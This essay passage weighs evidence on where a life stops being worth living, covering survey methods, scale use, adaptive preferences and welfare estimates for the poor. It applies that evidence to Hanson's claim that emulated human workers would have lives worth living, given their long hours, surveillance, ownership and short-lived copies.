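Economists often prefer to look at choices, and some have tried to work out the income at which life has zero value. Gary Becker, Tomas Philipson and Rodrigo Soares did this in *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (2005), where they give the value of a year of life as:

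u(c) = c^(1 − 1/γ) / (1 − 1/γ) + α

Here c is what a person consumes in the year, γ describes how willing people are to shift spending between years, and α is a constant that determines the level of consumption at which a year is worth nothing. They set γ at 1.25, which turns the first part of the formula into 5 × c^0.2. To find α, they used evidence about how much Americans will pay to reduce their risk of dying, which implied that a year of life is worth about 2.9 times what a person consumes in it. For an American consuming about 26,000 dollars a year, this makes α roughly −16.2. The value of a year is therefore zero when 5 × c^0.2 equals 16.2, at a consumption of about 350 dollars a year, or a dollar a day.

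Adjusted for inflation since the 1990s, that is perhaps a little over half of the World Bank's current extreme poverty line. On this estimate, most extremely poor people would have lives barely worth living, and the very poorest would not.

This result is uncertain because it extends a curve from 26,000 dollars down to 350 using evidence from the top end. If Americans valued a year of life at 2 times their consumption instead of 2.9, life would have zero value at an income of about 2,000 dollars. At 3.5 times, that income would be about 60 dollars. Nobody knows the American figure well enough to choose between these, and changing γ would also change the answer.

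Evidence from poor people suggests that the curve undervalues their lives. IDinsight's central estimate is that the people it surveyed in Ghana and Kenya valued preventing the death of someone aged five or over at 40,721 dollars, about 124 times their average yearly consumption. If the person saved would live another 40 years, that is roughly 3 times a year's consumption for each year of life, much like the American figure. On Becker and colleagues' curve, someone consuming 500 dollars a year would value a year of life at only about a third of a year's consumption.

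However, the IDinsight figure probably measures more than how good people find their lives. It draws partly on choices between community programmes that save lives and ones that give out cash, and many people said no amount of money could justify letting someone die. IDinsight's *Advancing the measurement of beneficiary preferences through updated methods* reports a similar result from 2025. About a quarter of respondents said no number of extra cash payments would persuade them to choose cash over saving one more child. A person who thinks every life is priceless would give the same answer about a miserable life as about a happy one.

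Decerf, Sterck and Hoy take a more direct approach in *For Shorter or Poorer*, a Melbourne Institute working paper (2025, revised March 2026). They asked nearly 20,000 people in seven countries, including India and Nigeria, to imagine having a painless disease that would kill them after a certain number of years. A drug would give them more years, but paying for it would leave them in poverty for the rest of their lives.

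Suppose the disease would kill you in 10 years and the drug would give you 5 more. Let a year out of poverty be worth 1, a year of being dead be worth 0, and θ be the share of a year's value that poverty takes away. Without the drug, you get 10 years worth 1 each. With it, you get 15 years worth 1 − θ each. Taking the drug is better only if 15 × (1 − θ) is greater than 10, which means θ is less than a third. By varying the number of years, Decerf and colleagues could estimate how θ was distributed in each country.

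Most of their estimates were between 0.5 and 1, and they suggest 0.75 as a reasonable middle value. At 0.75, a year in poverty is worth a quarter of a year out of it, and losing a year of life is as bad as spending 1.33 otherwise ordinary years in poverty. Even at 0.5, people would spend no more than two years in poverty to gain one extra year of life. Nigerians, who live in the poorest of the seven countries, gave the lowest estimates, with a median of 0.64 before adjusting for people caring less about distant years. In a separate question, 67 per cent of respondents thought most of their compatriots would rather live free from poverty until 50 than in poverty until 75.

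The study can't show that poor lives are below zero, although its result seems to count against Hanson by putting poverty much closer to death than to ordinary life. Decerf and colleagues assume that poverty is never worse than death because, they argue, nobody could design policy on any other basis. If someone said that life in poverty was not worth living and refused the drug every time, they gave her a θ of 1, which means that poverty is exactly as bad as death. Refusing the drug also doesn't imply that a life in poverty is worthless, because the drug would impoverish the years that a person would have had anyway.

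The poverty was also relative. In the United States it meant living on less than 16,800 dollars a year, which is rich by rural Kenyan standards, and in Nigeria less than 950 dollars. The respondents were internet users, usually much better educated than their compatriots, and most were imagining a fall from a better life, which would bring shame, broken plans and trouble for the family. Many said they were reluctant because the cost would affect their families or because their income was already too low. Someone who has always been poor would not face the same losses. The lower Nigerian estimates fit this idea, though other differences between the countries could also explain them.

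Becker and colleagues put the zero point at a very low income, Decerf and colleagues find that better-off people dread poverty almost as much as death, and IDinsight finds that poor people value their lives highly. IDinsight's evidence is the most relevant to Hanson's premise because it comes from people who live on very little, but it also mixes moral principle with self-interest more than the other evidence does.

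### How many people fall below zero

Grilo (2022), in *Global life satisfaction distribution*, estimated that 6.37 per cent of people in the world are below the neutral point. He combined the ladder scores of 142 countries from 2019 to 2021 into a single distribution with an average of 5.14. He set the neutral point at 0.949, a compromise between the estimate from Ghana and Kenya and a British one of 1 to 2.

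Grilo's distribution is probably too spread out. When estimating how much scores vary within each country, he divides by 0.95 where the standard formula divides by 1.96, which puts too many people near the top and bottom. The table therefore gives two sets of figures, one interpolated between the points he reports and the other from a bell curve with the same average and an illustrative standard deviation of 2.2.

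| Neutral point | Below it on Grilo's distribution | Below it on a narrower curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0.56 (lowest estimate) | 4% | 2% |
| 0.95 (Grilo's choice) | 6% | 3% |
| 2 (British Treasury guidance) | 15% | 8% |
| 2.82 (average of the eight estimates) | 22% | 15% |
| 5 (middle of the scale) | 47% | 47% |
| 6.05 (highest estimate) | 60% | 66% |

Most people in the world have lives worth living if the neutral point is anywhere up to about 5. The size of the minority whose lives are not worth living depends heavily on where in that range the neutral point falls.

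Among the very poor, even a modest change in the neutral point could change whether most people count as having lives worth living. The people IDinsight surveyed in Ghana and Kenya had an average ladder score of 2.8. If the neutral point is 0.56, the average person there gains more than 2 points of welfare a year. If it is 2.82, she gains almost nothing, and if it is 5, she loses more than 2 points a year. Assuming that about half of them score above the average, Hanson can claim that most people in such places have lives worth living only if the neutral point is below about 3. Most of the questions about death yield a neutral point that low, but the questions about balance don't.

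## How happiness reports can mislead

Even if researchers knew exactly where the neutral point lies, they would need accurate scores to compare with it, and scores can mislead in two ways. A farmer might think her life is going fairly well but answer 4 because she keeps the higher numbers for chiefs and film stars, so her score understates her own judgement. Another farmer might answer 7 and mean it, but only because she gave up hoping long ago for medicine, rest or any say in how her family spends its money. Her score matches her judgement, but that judgement may be a poor guide to how well her life is going.

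Researchers can use better surveys to study the misuse of numbers, but not to settle whether a resigned person's contentment is real welfare, because that depends partly on what welfare is.

### Different numbers for the same life

The Happier Lives Institute illustrates differences in scale use with two people, Peter and Anna. Peter picks a higher number than Anna at any given level of well-being. Suppose, to use invented figures, that Peter would give 6 to a life with zero welfare, Anna would give it 2, and each step stands for one unit of welfare for both. If Peter answers 5 and Anna answers 4, his welfare is −1 and hers is +2. A researcher who assumed a neutral point of 4.5 for everyone would wrongly conclude that Peter was better off than Anna, and that his life was good for him while hers was bad for her.

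If such differences are random, they roughly cancel out when researchers average over many people, but not when they count how many people are below a given level. Suppose everyone in a village has a welfare of +1, but a third of the villagers report two points too high, a third report two points too low, and the rest are accurate. The average is still +1, yet a third of the village seems to have lives not worth living. If everyone were at −1 instead, a third would seem to have lives worth living. Random differences can therefore create or enlarge an apparent minority on the other side of zero, but they are less likely to change which side most people appear to be on.

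Systematic differences in how people answer are a bigger problem than random ones, since a larger sample doesn't remove them. They might explain why, as the institute mentions, French people report surprisingly low satisfaction and women report more satisfaction than men despite doing worse on many objective measures. Changing only the order or wording of questions can also produce substantial differences between randomly chosen groups, so answers depend on more than how people's lives are going.

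### Testing scale use with imaginary lives

The usual test uses vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. According to the World Bank's *Living Standards Measurement Study*, the approach comes from the political scientist Gary King and his co-authors, who applied it to people's reports of their health and political influence.

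One of the institute's vignettes describes Christina, who is 30 and generally happy. She earns well but finds her work meaningless, rarely sees her close friends, enjoys a relationship that began a year ago, and has headaches twice a week. If Peter rates Christina's satisfaction at 9, Anna rates it at 5, and both imagine the same life, then Peter's ratings run four points higher than Anna's. Peter rates his own satisfaction at 5 and Anna rates hers at 4. Subtracting four points from Peter's rating puts him at 1 on Anna's scale, well below her. This correction ranks the two correctly, but it doesn't show whether either life is worth living, because we still don't know where zero lies on Anna's scale.

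The method assumes that people imagine the same life when they read the same description, and that they rate Christina the way they rate themselves. Both assumptions are risky when researchers compare rich and poor countries. Someone with painkillers at home may think headaches twice a week are trivial, while someone who carries water for a living may think they are serious.

In the institute's British pilot, half of the 128 participants rated three vignettes from earlier research, which mostly gave facts such as income, marriage and back pain, and 78 per cent put them in the intended order. The other half rated three new vignettes that said more about the person's state of mind, and every participant put these in the intended order. This suggests that people agree more easily about a life when they know how it feels to the person living it. Participants also rated the darkness of circles,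 the size of angles and how much of a square some triangles filled, and at least 93 per cent ranked each set as intended. But people can agree on an order and still give different numbers, and the sample was too small to estimate how comparable the numbers were.

The most relevant tests took place in poorer countries. In *Can Subjective Questions on Economic Welfare Be Trusted?*, Ravallion, Himelein and Beegle (2016) asked people in Tajikistan, Guatemala and Tanzania to score imaginary households as well as their own. People used very different scales, which led the researchers to doubt the meaning of a "subjective poverty rate", the share of people who consider themselves poor. However, they found that these differences caused only small errors in estimates of how scores relate to factors such as income. An earlier study of Tajikistan by Beegle, Himelein and Ravallion had similar results.

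These studies asked about economic position, not happiness, but they help show which of Hanson's claims is less certain. If the relationship between economic position and scores is nearly unbiased, poor people probably don't use the scale very differently from richer people in the same country, which supports comparing their scores. But Hanson's claim that most poor people have lives worth living is a count of people on one side of a threshold, like a subjective poverty rate, and differences in scale use make this kind of figure the hardest to interpret.

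Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2023), in *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, try to correct each person's answers for how she uses the scale. They ask calibration questions, which have the same objective answer for everyone, to measure where a person tends to centre her answers and how widely she spreads them. Someone who never goes above 7 or below 3, for example, may feel as strongly as someone who uses the whole scale. Among about 3,350 online workers, they found substantial differences in scale use that were correlated with demographic characteristics, so the differences weren't just random noise. Online workers don't represent subsistence farmers well, though, and nobody has yet shown whether the very poor use higher or lower numbers than the rich would for the same life.

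### Can ordered answers rank average happiness?

Even if everyone used the scale in the same way, we would know only the order of "very happy", "quite happy" and "not very happy", not how far apart they are.

Suppose all 100 people in one village are quite happy, while in another village 60 are very happy and 40 are not very happy. If "very happy" counts as 3, "quite happy" as 2 and "not very happy" as 1, the first village averages 2 and the second averages 2.2. But if the step from "not very" to "quite" is twice as large as the step from "quite" to "very", "not very happy" should count as 0. The first village still averages 2, but the second now averages 1.8, so the ranking reverses even though everyone's answers are the same.

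*The sad truth about happiness scales* (Bond and Lang, 2019) argues that researchers can almost never rank the average happiness of two groups from their answers to happiness questions without further assumptions. The answer categories are also so broad that people who give the same answer may differ in how happy they are, as Bond explained to Purdue University (2019).

When a happiness question has three possible answers, group A is certain to be happier on average than group B only if nobody in A chooses the lowest answer, nobody in B chooses the highest, and the share of A choosing the highest is at least as large as the share of B choosing the middle one. Bond and Lang (2018) examined nine well-known findings about happiness in their empirical appendix and never found data that met these conditions.

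Their appendix also shows how this affects the rank of Nigeria, which came first in Hanson's survey. They ranked 59 countries using World Values Survey answers from 2010 to 2014, under different assumptions about how happiness is distributed within each country. Nigeria ranks fifth if happiness follows a bell curve, first if the happiest people are far above everyone else, as the richest Americans are in wealth, and last if the unhappiest are equally far below. Ghana and Pakistan fall almost as far, while the United States stays between 17th and 26th. Nigeria's rank changes so much because its answers are unusually spread out, with many people at the top and a fair number near the bottom.

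This is a serious objection to ranking countries, but it weakens Hanson's modest conclusion less. Changing the distances between answers can't move anyone across the neutral point. In 2012, about 84 per cent of Nigerians who answered said they were very or quite happy. If those answers mean that a life is worth living, most respondents have such lives even under the assumption that ranks Nigeria last. The objection matters much more for the strong conclusion, because the distances between answers affect total welfare.

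Kaiser and Vendrik (2020), in *How Threatening Are Transformations of Happiness Scales to Subjective Wellbeing Research?*, reply that findings are harder to reverse than Bond and Lang suggest. Their main example is the United States between 1973 and 2006. As national income rose, fewer people called themselves "very happy", but fewer also said they were "not too happy". Average happiness therefore rose only if the step from "not too happy" to "pretty happy" was more than 2.11 times as large as the step from "pretty happy" to "very happy". No spacing of the three answers produced a statistically significant rise.

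Such a reversal is possible only when a factor pushes people in different directions at different points on the scale. If higher income reduced the share of people at or below each point, no respacing of the answers could make it look harmful. Kaiser and Vendrik also argue that people treat the steps on a scale as roughly equal. In German data, they found that reversals were impossible or implausible for almost all the variables they studied.

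This is a good reply about the spacing of answers, but Kaiser and Vendrik deliberately leave aside differences in how people use the scale. Bond and Lang rejected the assumption of common scale use wherever their data allowed a test. Kaiser and Vendrik also accept that uneven spacing seems to be a bigger problem for questions with as few as three answers. The World Values Survey question has only four, so their defence is probably stronger for the ladder than for the "very happy" answers that Hanson cites.

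Kaiser has since tested the spacing directly. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (Kaiser and Lepinteur 2025, since revised) reports an April 2026 survey in which 1,127 people in Britain and the United States placed the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line to show how far apart they seemed. The researchers scored each person's spacing from 0 (all steps equal) to 1 (a single step covers the whole distance). Their preferred estimate of the average was 0.17. They call this departure from equal spacing mild, which seems fair, though placing the numbers at random would score only about 0.3.

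Even mild unevenness in the scale can matter. Kaiser and Lepinteur re-ran the analyses in 73 economics papers on well-being and found that a plausible respacing of the scale could reverse about 25 per cent of the results. Allowing any respacing, however strange, raised this to about 60 per cent. Results that were precisely estimated or came from natural experiments were less likely to reverse. The evidence therefore falls somewhere between the two sides of the dispute. Most published findings survive reasonable assumptions, but one in four is a high failure rate, and researchers had rarely checked for the problem.

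### Middling answers, polite answers and translation

People also avoid some numbers when they rate their satisfaction. Sechel (2015), in *Essays on the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being across Countries*, found that the number of responses drops sharply below 5 on a scale from 1 to 10. She suggests that people are reluctant to admit, perhaps even to themselves, that they are dissatisfied. Falling income, failing health and loss of trust in others tend not to overcome this reluctance, but changes in employment or marriage do.

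Poor people, who are often also in bad health, may be reluctant to report low satisfaction, so their scores may be too high at the lower end. If the neutral point is around 5, this could make someone's welfare look positive when it is negative. If it is near 2, as most questions about death suggest, someone who answers 5 when she really means 4 is above it either way. The reluctance also can't be universal, because IDinsight's respondents placed themselves low on a ladder, though many took the ladder to be about money, and being poor may be easier to admit than being unhappy.

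Some respondents round their answers to a few favourite numbers. Barrington-Leigh (2024) found that education and, less strongly, income predict who rounds, and that researchers who ignore rounding underestimate how much income matters for satisfaction. This suggests that uncorrected scores make poor people look somewhat too satisfied compared with rich people.

Politeness probably biases reports in the same direction. In *Survey Design and the Analysis of Satisfaction* (2011), Gabriella Conti and Stephen Pudney found that British workers reported more job satisfaction to an interviewer than on a private form. A villager talking to an educated stranger from the city may feel more pressure to appear happy, especially with relatives listening. But she may also exaggerate her troubles if she thinks the stranger can bring help. Researchers often visit very poor villages on behalf of charities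 or governments, so it is hard to say which effect is larger.

Translation could push answers either way. The linguist Anna Wierzbicka has argued that the English word "happy" is weaker than its nearest equivalents in languages such as French, German and Polish. An English speaker can be happy with a hotel room, but a word closer to "blissful" would sound odd there. Translators face this problem repeatedly in a country with as many languages as Nigeria. If the local word for "quite happy" means something like "not in trouble", it would be a mistake to count everyone who chooses it as having a good life. Numbered scales have fewer words to translate, but people still need to understand what the top and bottom stand for.

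### Wants that shrink to fit

A very poor woman may say she is satisfied even when interviewers, translators and respondents make no mistakes. Some philosophers and economists would not take her answer as good evidence that her life goes well.

Their main reason is adaptive preference, a wish or judgement that has adjusted down to what a person believes she can get. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, named his book on the subject *Sour Grapes* (1983), after the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster holds that the person neither chooses this change nor is aware of it. He distinguishes it from deliberately training oneself to want less, as a Stoic might.

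The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to long-term poverty. He argues that people with no prospect of better lives learn to take pleasure in small mercies and to want only what seems possible. A measure based on pleasure or satisfied desires will then understate their deprivation. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives the example of Jayamma, who worked at a brick kiln in southern India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and never promoted them, but Jayamma did not protest because she accepted that as the way things were. Sen and Nussbaum conclude that we should look at what people are able to do and be, as well as how satisfied they are.

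Sen's best-known evidence comes from a 1944 health survey at Singur, near Calcutta, a year after the Bengal famine. He reports in *Commodities and Capabilities* (1985) that 48.5 per cent of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with 2.5 per cent of widows. Widows in Bengal were an especially deprived group, and there was little reason to think they were healthier than the men. Nearly all of the difference came from the vaguer complaint of indifferent health, which 45.6 per cent of the widowers and none of the widows reported. About 3 per cent of the widowers and 2.5 per cent of the widows said they were ill.

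The widows reported illness about as often as the men, but did not complain about feeling less than well. Sen takes this as a sign of how little they had learned to expect. Or they may have noticed that they felt unwell but thought it improper to say so, in which case they misreported their judgement out of politeness. The survey can't distinguish these explanations. It also covered health, not happiness. The widowers had lived through the same famine and complained freely, so the women's low status seems a more likely cause of their silence than hardship alone.

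The example still shows that answers from a very deprived group can be far too favourable. This matters for premise 3 of Hanson's argument because someone who has learned not to mention feeling weak or unwell could call herself quite happy even though her life is bad for her.

### Contented peasants and overrated lives

Carol Graham, an economist at the Brookings Institution, describes a similar puzzle in *Happiness Around the World* (2009). A poor peasant with little information about other lives says he is very happy, while a millionaire says he is miserable. In Peru, she found that many people whose incomes had risen sharply thought their situation had got worse. She calls them frustrated achievers. Their expectations had apparently grown faster than their incomes, while people who stayed poor had adjusted to what they had.

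Graham's example of the peasant suggests that comparing rich and poor people by their happiness reports is unreliable, since the gap in reports may be smaller than the gap in living conditions. The example doesn't show that the peasant's life is bad for him. His low expectations may hide misery, or they may be part of the reason he isn't miserable.

Adaptation also has limits. The poorest countries have some of the lowest ladder scores in the world, which would not happen if poor people always learned to be satisfied. People who choose step 2 or 3 can evidently still imagine better lives. Adaptive preference is therefore a more serious objection to Hanson's "very happy" Nigerians than to the ladder scores. It could, however, affect where poor people put the neutral point. Someone who has learned to put up with almost anything may say that only step 0 is worse than death, which would make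 her own step 2 look well above neutral.

In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), Benatar argues that nearly everyone, rich or poor, overrates the quality of their own life. People remember good experiences more readily than bad ones and are too optimistic about the future. They get used to what is wrong with their lives and stop counting it. They also judge their lives by comparison with other people's, so they overlook whatever everyone suffers. His examples include hunger, thirst, tiredness and being too hot or too cold, which take up more of an ordinary day than people notice.

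Benatar admits that optimism is the only one of these tendencies that always makes people judge their lives too favourably. Comparing themselves with luckier people, for instance, makes their lives look worse. If Deaton is right that people in poor countries judge their lives by a global standard, comparison lowers their ladder scores. But if they answer a question about happiness by thinking of neighbours who are equally tired and hungry, comparison is more likely to raise their answers.

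Unlike Graham's puzzle, Benatar's claim casts direct doubt on whether people's welfare is positive. If everyone overrates life by the same amount, comparisons between rich and poor still hold, but some lives that seem barely good are really bad. This would affect the poor most, because more of them are close to the neutral point.

But even if people are biased, Benatar has to show that the bias is large enough that most apparently good lives are actually bad, and for that he needs some other measure of how well they go. Listing discomforts isn't enough, because someone can be mildly thirsty several times a day and enjoy each drink. Reports of yesterday's feelings avoid much of the problem with memory, and in the Gallup data good feelings are still more common than bad ones. These data don't refute him, because they don't measure how strong the feelings were, but they suggest that people aren't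 simply inventing a happy past.

### When adaptation makes life better

Adaptation can change how a person feels as well as what she says. Two women who have carried heavy loads for twenty years might both now say that their backs are fine. One is in pain all day and has stopped mentioning it. The other has grown stronger, found an easier way to carry the load, and rarely thinks about her back. Only the first woman's answer would mislead an interviewer about how she feels.

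For a hedonist, adaptation of the second kind is a real improvement, so the happiness report needs no correction. A desire theorist may disagree if the woman would want much more once she knew what was possible. An objective list theorist can accept that she feels well and still hold that her lack of education or freedom makes her life worse. Sen and Nussbaum mainly make this last point. Their argument shows that contentment isn't all that matters, but it doesn't show that contented poor people have lives not worth living.

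In a 2005 study of kidney patients on dialysis, Jason Riis and colleagues tested whether adaptation changes how people feel. They gave patients and healthy people small computers that prompted them to record their mood at random times, and found no evidence that the patients felt worse than the healthy people. Healthy people who imagined being on dialysis expected to be much less happy than the patients were. The healthy people also underestimated their own usual mood, the opposite of what Benatar would predict.

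The dialysis study supports Hanson's suspicion that comfortable people misjudge poor lives. Someone imagining poverty thinks about losing her house and salary, and forgets that a poor person's day also includes jokes, meals and friends. But dialysis patients in a rich country usually have enough to eat, and adapting to a treatment may be easier than adapting to hunger. Outsiders can also overestimate how good poor lives are, if they visit a village for an afternoon and see only the smiles. People who have been both poor and comfortable may be the best judges, though those who escaped poverty are unusual and may remember it inaccurately.

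Poor people also adapt to improvements. In *The Half-Life of Happiness* (2018), Sebastian Galiani, Paul Gertler and Raimundo Undurraga studied slum families in Latin America who received simple but much better houses. Their satisfaction rose substantially, but about 60 per cent of the gain disappeared over the next eight months or so. The pleasure of the new house may have worn off, or the families may have started to judge their lives by a higher standard, in which case they were still better off than their scores suggested.

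People who have adapted to poverty probably give more favourable reports than they would if they had just become poor. Whether those reports are too favourable depends on how much their lives have changed and how much only their standards have. Evidence from Afghanistan suggests that feelings can't adapt to everything. In early 2009, Graham and Soumya Chattopadhyay found that Afghans were happier than the world average despite decades of war, but Gallup now finds fewer positive emotions there than anywhere else.

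### What the reports agree with

Happiness reports are related to other parts of people's lives, including their behaviour, which would be unlikely if the reports were mostly politeness or self-deception. In a 2006 review, Daniel Kahneman and Alan Krueger list several correlates of higher reported happiness or satisfaction, including frequent smiling, good sleep, better self-reported health and higher happiness ratings from friends. Kaiser and Lepinteur cite research by Kaiser and Andrew Oswald showing that people who are less satisfied with their job or home are more likely to leave it later, with the chance of leaving changing fairly evenly along the satisfaction scale.

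Reported satisfaction also agrees to some extent with other measures when countries are compared. Sechel found that countries with more satisfied people tend to have longer life expectancy and more education, but found no significant relationship with income per person. Countries differ in many other ways, so this is weaker evidence than agreement between a person's answer and her own later behaviour.

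These results are a good reason to think that a person who answers 7 is usually doing better than a similar person who answers 3. They are less helpful for judging whether either person's life is good or bad for them overall. If everyone added three points to their true score, the answers would be just as strongly correlated with friends' ratings, sleep and decisions to leave a job, but some people who answered 4 would have lives that were bad for them. Much of the evidence also comes from rich countries, where an unhappy worker can usually afford to leave. A labourer in Udaipur who hates his work may stay for years because his family would go hungry if he left, so his staying is much weaker evidence of how he feels.

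## How an emulated worker's life would differ from a poor person's

Poor people's reports about their lives are relevant to emulations only if emulations would live at least as well as poor people do, which is premise 4 of Hanson's argument. Poverty brings hunger, illness, pain, squalor and the deaths of children, and emulations could escape most of these. But they could also face conditions that few poor people do, such as almost continuous work, constant surveillance, ownership by someone else, and an end to their lives when their employer has no more use for them.

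### Hardships an emulation could escape

An emulation in virtual reality need not be hungry, ill or dirty. In a talk about *The Age of Em*, Hanson says that even luxurious surroundings would be very cheap, because they are "just a few bits".

Illness has a large effect on how people feel. *Are You Happy While You Work?* (Bryson and MacKerron, 2013) used a British phone app that prompted people at random times to rate their happiness from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("extremely") and to pick what they were doing from a list of 40 activities. Nearly 21,000 workers gave 1.3 million answers. Being sick in bed lowered happiness by 20.4 points, by far the worst effect of any activity. The app's users were mostly young and well off, so many of the sick probably had flu in a warm bedroom. A labourer with malaria and no medicine presumably feels worse.

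An emulation can't catch malaria, but she could still feel pain and hunger without a body. The brain produces both feelings, and people who have lost a leg often feel pain in the missing foot. An emulated brain would still have the circuits for both, and whoever runs it would decide what signals those circuits receive. They could therefore cause her pain or spare her from it, which is why Caplan's worry about threats matters. She might also inherit depression or chronic pain from the original brain.

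Grief for a child doesn't depend on having a body either. Catherine Rogers and colleagues (2008) found that American parents who had lost a child were still more depressed an average of 18 years later than similar parents who hadn't. Emulations would suffer this grief less often, mainly because few of them would have children, as Hanson predicts. But an emulation copied from a mother would remember her children and might hardly see them again. If she runs at a thousand times human speed, one year of her human daughter's life would last a thousand years for her, longer than her whole career. She could slow down for a visit, but her colleagues would live through about six weeks during each hour she was away.

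People get used to beautiful surroundings, so these probably matter less than freedom from illness and pain. The Latin American slum families who received better houses lost most of their gain in satisfaction within about eight months. In a study by Christopher Hsee and Raegan Tennant, a larger e-reader screen made people happier at first. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, draws the lesson from this study that it takes more and more things to keep people happy. An emulation who has always had an ocean view may rarely notice it, just as people in rich countries rarely notice that their floors are dry.

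### How people feel while they work

An emulation working 12 hours a day, as Hanson expects, with no days off would work 4,380 hours a year. Americans averaged 1,790 in the early 2010s, according to Chicago Booth's *Why You're Working Too Hard*, which reports research suggesting that people already work and earn more than is good for their happiness.

In Bryson and MacKerron's data, work ranked second-lowest for happiness, above only being sick in bed. Workers averaged 69 when not working and about 61 when working. When the researchers compared each person only with herself and allowed for whatever else she was doing, work lowered happiness by 5.4 points. At that rate, someone who works 12 hours a day instead of 8 loses about as much happiness as someone who spends one hour a day sick in bed. The extra hours might lower happiness by more, because working on a weekday evening lowered it by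 about 8 points. Even so, a poor person who is ill one day in seven would be happier if she exchanged the illness for four more hours of work every day.

This calculation is rough. It assumes that the twelfth hour of work feels no worse than ordinary evening work does to a British professional, and that the hundredth day in a row feels no worse than the first. How bad work feels also depends on the conditions. Working at home lowered happiness by less than half as much as working at a workplace, and people who chatted while working were about as happy as people who weren't working. Work lowered happiness by about 3 points less in households with incomes below £12,000 than in middle-income households. The researchers suggest that poorer people may value the pay more or enjoy their leisure less.

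Pressure may be much of what makes work unpleasant. When Bryson and MacKerron compared moments at which people were equally relaxed, the effect of work on happiness shrank from about 8 points to less than 1. But feeling relaxed is so close to feeling happy that this comparison may hide some of the effect. If pressure is the main cause, it is a concern for emulations, because Hanson expects their economy to be more competitive than ours and to punish workers more.

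Work looks much better when people judge their lives as a whole. In a shorter article for the London School of Economics, Bryson and MacKerron note that people who lose their jobs become much less satisfied with their lives and recover only when they find work again. Constant work might therefore lower an emulation's mood and raise her life evaluation. A hedonist would then think the work was bad for her, but a desire theorist might not. But these studies mostly compare having a job with having none, so they don't show that people are more satisfied with 12 hours of work than with 8.

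None of this settles whether an hour of work is good or bad in itself. A score of 61 is fairly high on a scale that starts at "not at all" happy, but the scale has no obvious neutral point. The philosopher Nick Bostrom leaves the question open in *Superintelligence* (2014). According to *Superintelligence 18*, a reading group's guide to the book, he considers how people feel about work now, whether people who like work would probably be selected, the absence of miseries such as injury, and whether being happy would help emulations work harder.

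### Being poor when everyone is poor

Research in rich countries supports Hanson's expectation that poverty hurts less where nearly everyone is poor. In *Neighbors as Negatives* (2005), Erzo Luttmer found that Americans with the same income were less happy if their neighbours earned more. A rise in the neighbours' earnings reduced a person's happiness about as much as an equal fall in their own income. This kind of envy doesn't depend on having a body, so emulations would presumably feel it too.

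But premise 4 compares emulations with the world's poor, who also live mostly among poor people. Martin Ravallion and Michael Lokshin studied Malawi, one of the world's poorest countries, and found that relative deprivation was not a concern for most people there. It mattered mainly to the comparatively well off, most of whom lived in towns. So a Malawian farmer already has most of the advantage Hanson expects emulations to have.

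In some ways emulations might be worse off than the farmer. They would know that biological humans had become enormously rich. Scott Alexander, in his *Book Review* of *The Age of Em*, imagines these humans spending on a cheeseburger what would keep thousands of emulations in luxury for their whole lives. If Deaton is right that poor people today judge their lives by a global standard, emulations might judge theirs by a human standard. Hanson also predicts a class system among emulations, with the faster ones ranking higher. An emulation could also compare herself with her own copies, and nobody knows whether falling behind someone with exactly the same abilities hurts more or less than falling behind anyone else.

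### Surveillance, ownership and obsolescence

Hanson predicts that emulations would keep recordings of their whole lives and that the police could send short-lived copies to search private files and report only crimes. Teams might read the surface of one another's minds. Emulations would also agree to spend some of their time in simulations they couldn't tell from reality, and suspecting that they were in one would make them especially loyal. In 2022, Daniel Ravid and colleagues reviewed studies of electronic monitoring at work and found that monitored workers were more stressed and performed no better. People in a crowded village also have little privacy, but their neighbours don't have recordings of everything they've done.

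Being owned would make a bigger difference. Caplan (2016) expects "a large majority" of emulations to be effectively slaves, because most humans wouldn't see them as human and the law would reflect that view. In the reading group's discussion of Bostrom, a participant who appears to be Hanson objected that having a low wage is "just not like being a slave", and that most people in history were poor without living like slaves. Another participant replied that slaves in many societies had better housing than many of the free poor.

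The objection is right that poverty differs from slavery, but that difference also limits Hanson's evidence. The poor people surveyed in Nigeria, Ghana and Kenya were mostly free, so we can learn little from their answers about owned workers. Paolo Verme (2009) found that a sense of freedom and control over one's life predicted satisfaction better than income or health did. Part of the reason may be that satisfied people feel freer, but the finding gives no reason to expect owned workers to be as satisfied as free workers with the same comforts.

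Alexander worries that a boss could control the switch to a worker's reward centre, which would be worse than slavery. If the switch produces real pleasure, a hedonist may have to conclude that her life is very good. But a hedonist would see no benefit to her if it produces only a drive to keep working, like the drive that brought Berridge's rats back to the electrified rod.

An emulated worker would become obsolete more slowly. Hanson expects an emulation to work for a century or more of experienced time before her mind becomes too inflexible to compete. She could foresee her decline by watching older copies of herself, though emulations that run at slower speeds might find that their jobs changed before their careers ended. Unemployed humans are much less satisfied with their lives, but a German study that Bryson and MacKerron cite found that spending more time on things they enjoy could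 make up for this in their day-to-day mood. An emulation with savings might do the same.

Her retirement might not last long, however. In Alexander's example, running an emulation at human speed costs 100 dollars a year. If she has saved 10 dollars and earns 1 per cent interest, she can afford to run at a thousandth of human speed forever, experiencing one week about every 20 years. Hanson expects the whole era to last only a year or two of ordinary time, and two years at that speed would feel like less than 18 hours. Returns would probably be much higher in an economy that doubles every month, so she could afford to run faster. But she would still depend on a civilisation that changes enormously in what feels to her like minutes.

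### Remembering leisure and living work

Everything so far concerns emulations who continue for years. Short-lived copies would do most of the work, and their lives would be much less like a poor person's.

In his talk, Hanson describes an emulated plumber who remembers working only two hours a day for the last 20 years. Each day, when he was ready for work, he split into a thousand copies, which each did a two-hour job, and only one of them continued to the next day. Hanson says that the plumber was objectively working over 99 per cent of the time but subjectively had "a life of leisure". That percentage is right, because the thousand copies work 2,000 hours a day in total and the one who continues has perhaps 14 waking hours of leisure.

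Alexander describes a more extreme arrangement, in which the original never works. Suppose she enjoys 16 waking hours a day, each worth +2 to her. Every morning her employer makes 1,000 copies of her, and each copy works for 12 hours and then ends. Whether the arrangement is good depends on how much an hour of work is worth to a copy.

| Each day | If an hour of work is worth +1 | If an hour of work is worth −1 |
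|---|---|---|
| The original's 16 hours of leisure | +32 | +32 |
| The copies' 12,000 hours of work | +12,000 | −12,000 |
| Total | +12,032 | −11,968 |
| What each copy remembers of the day before | A day off | A day off |

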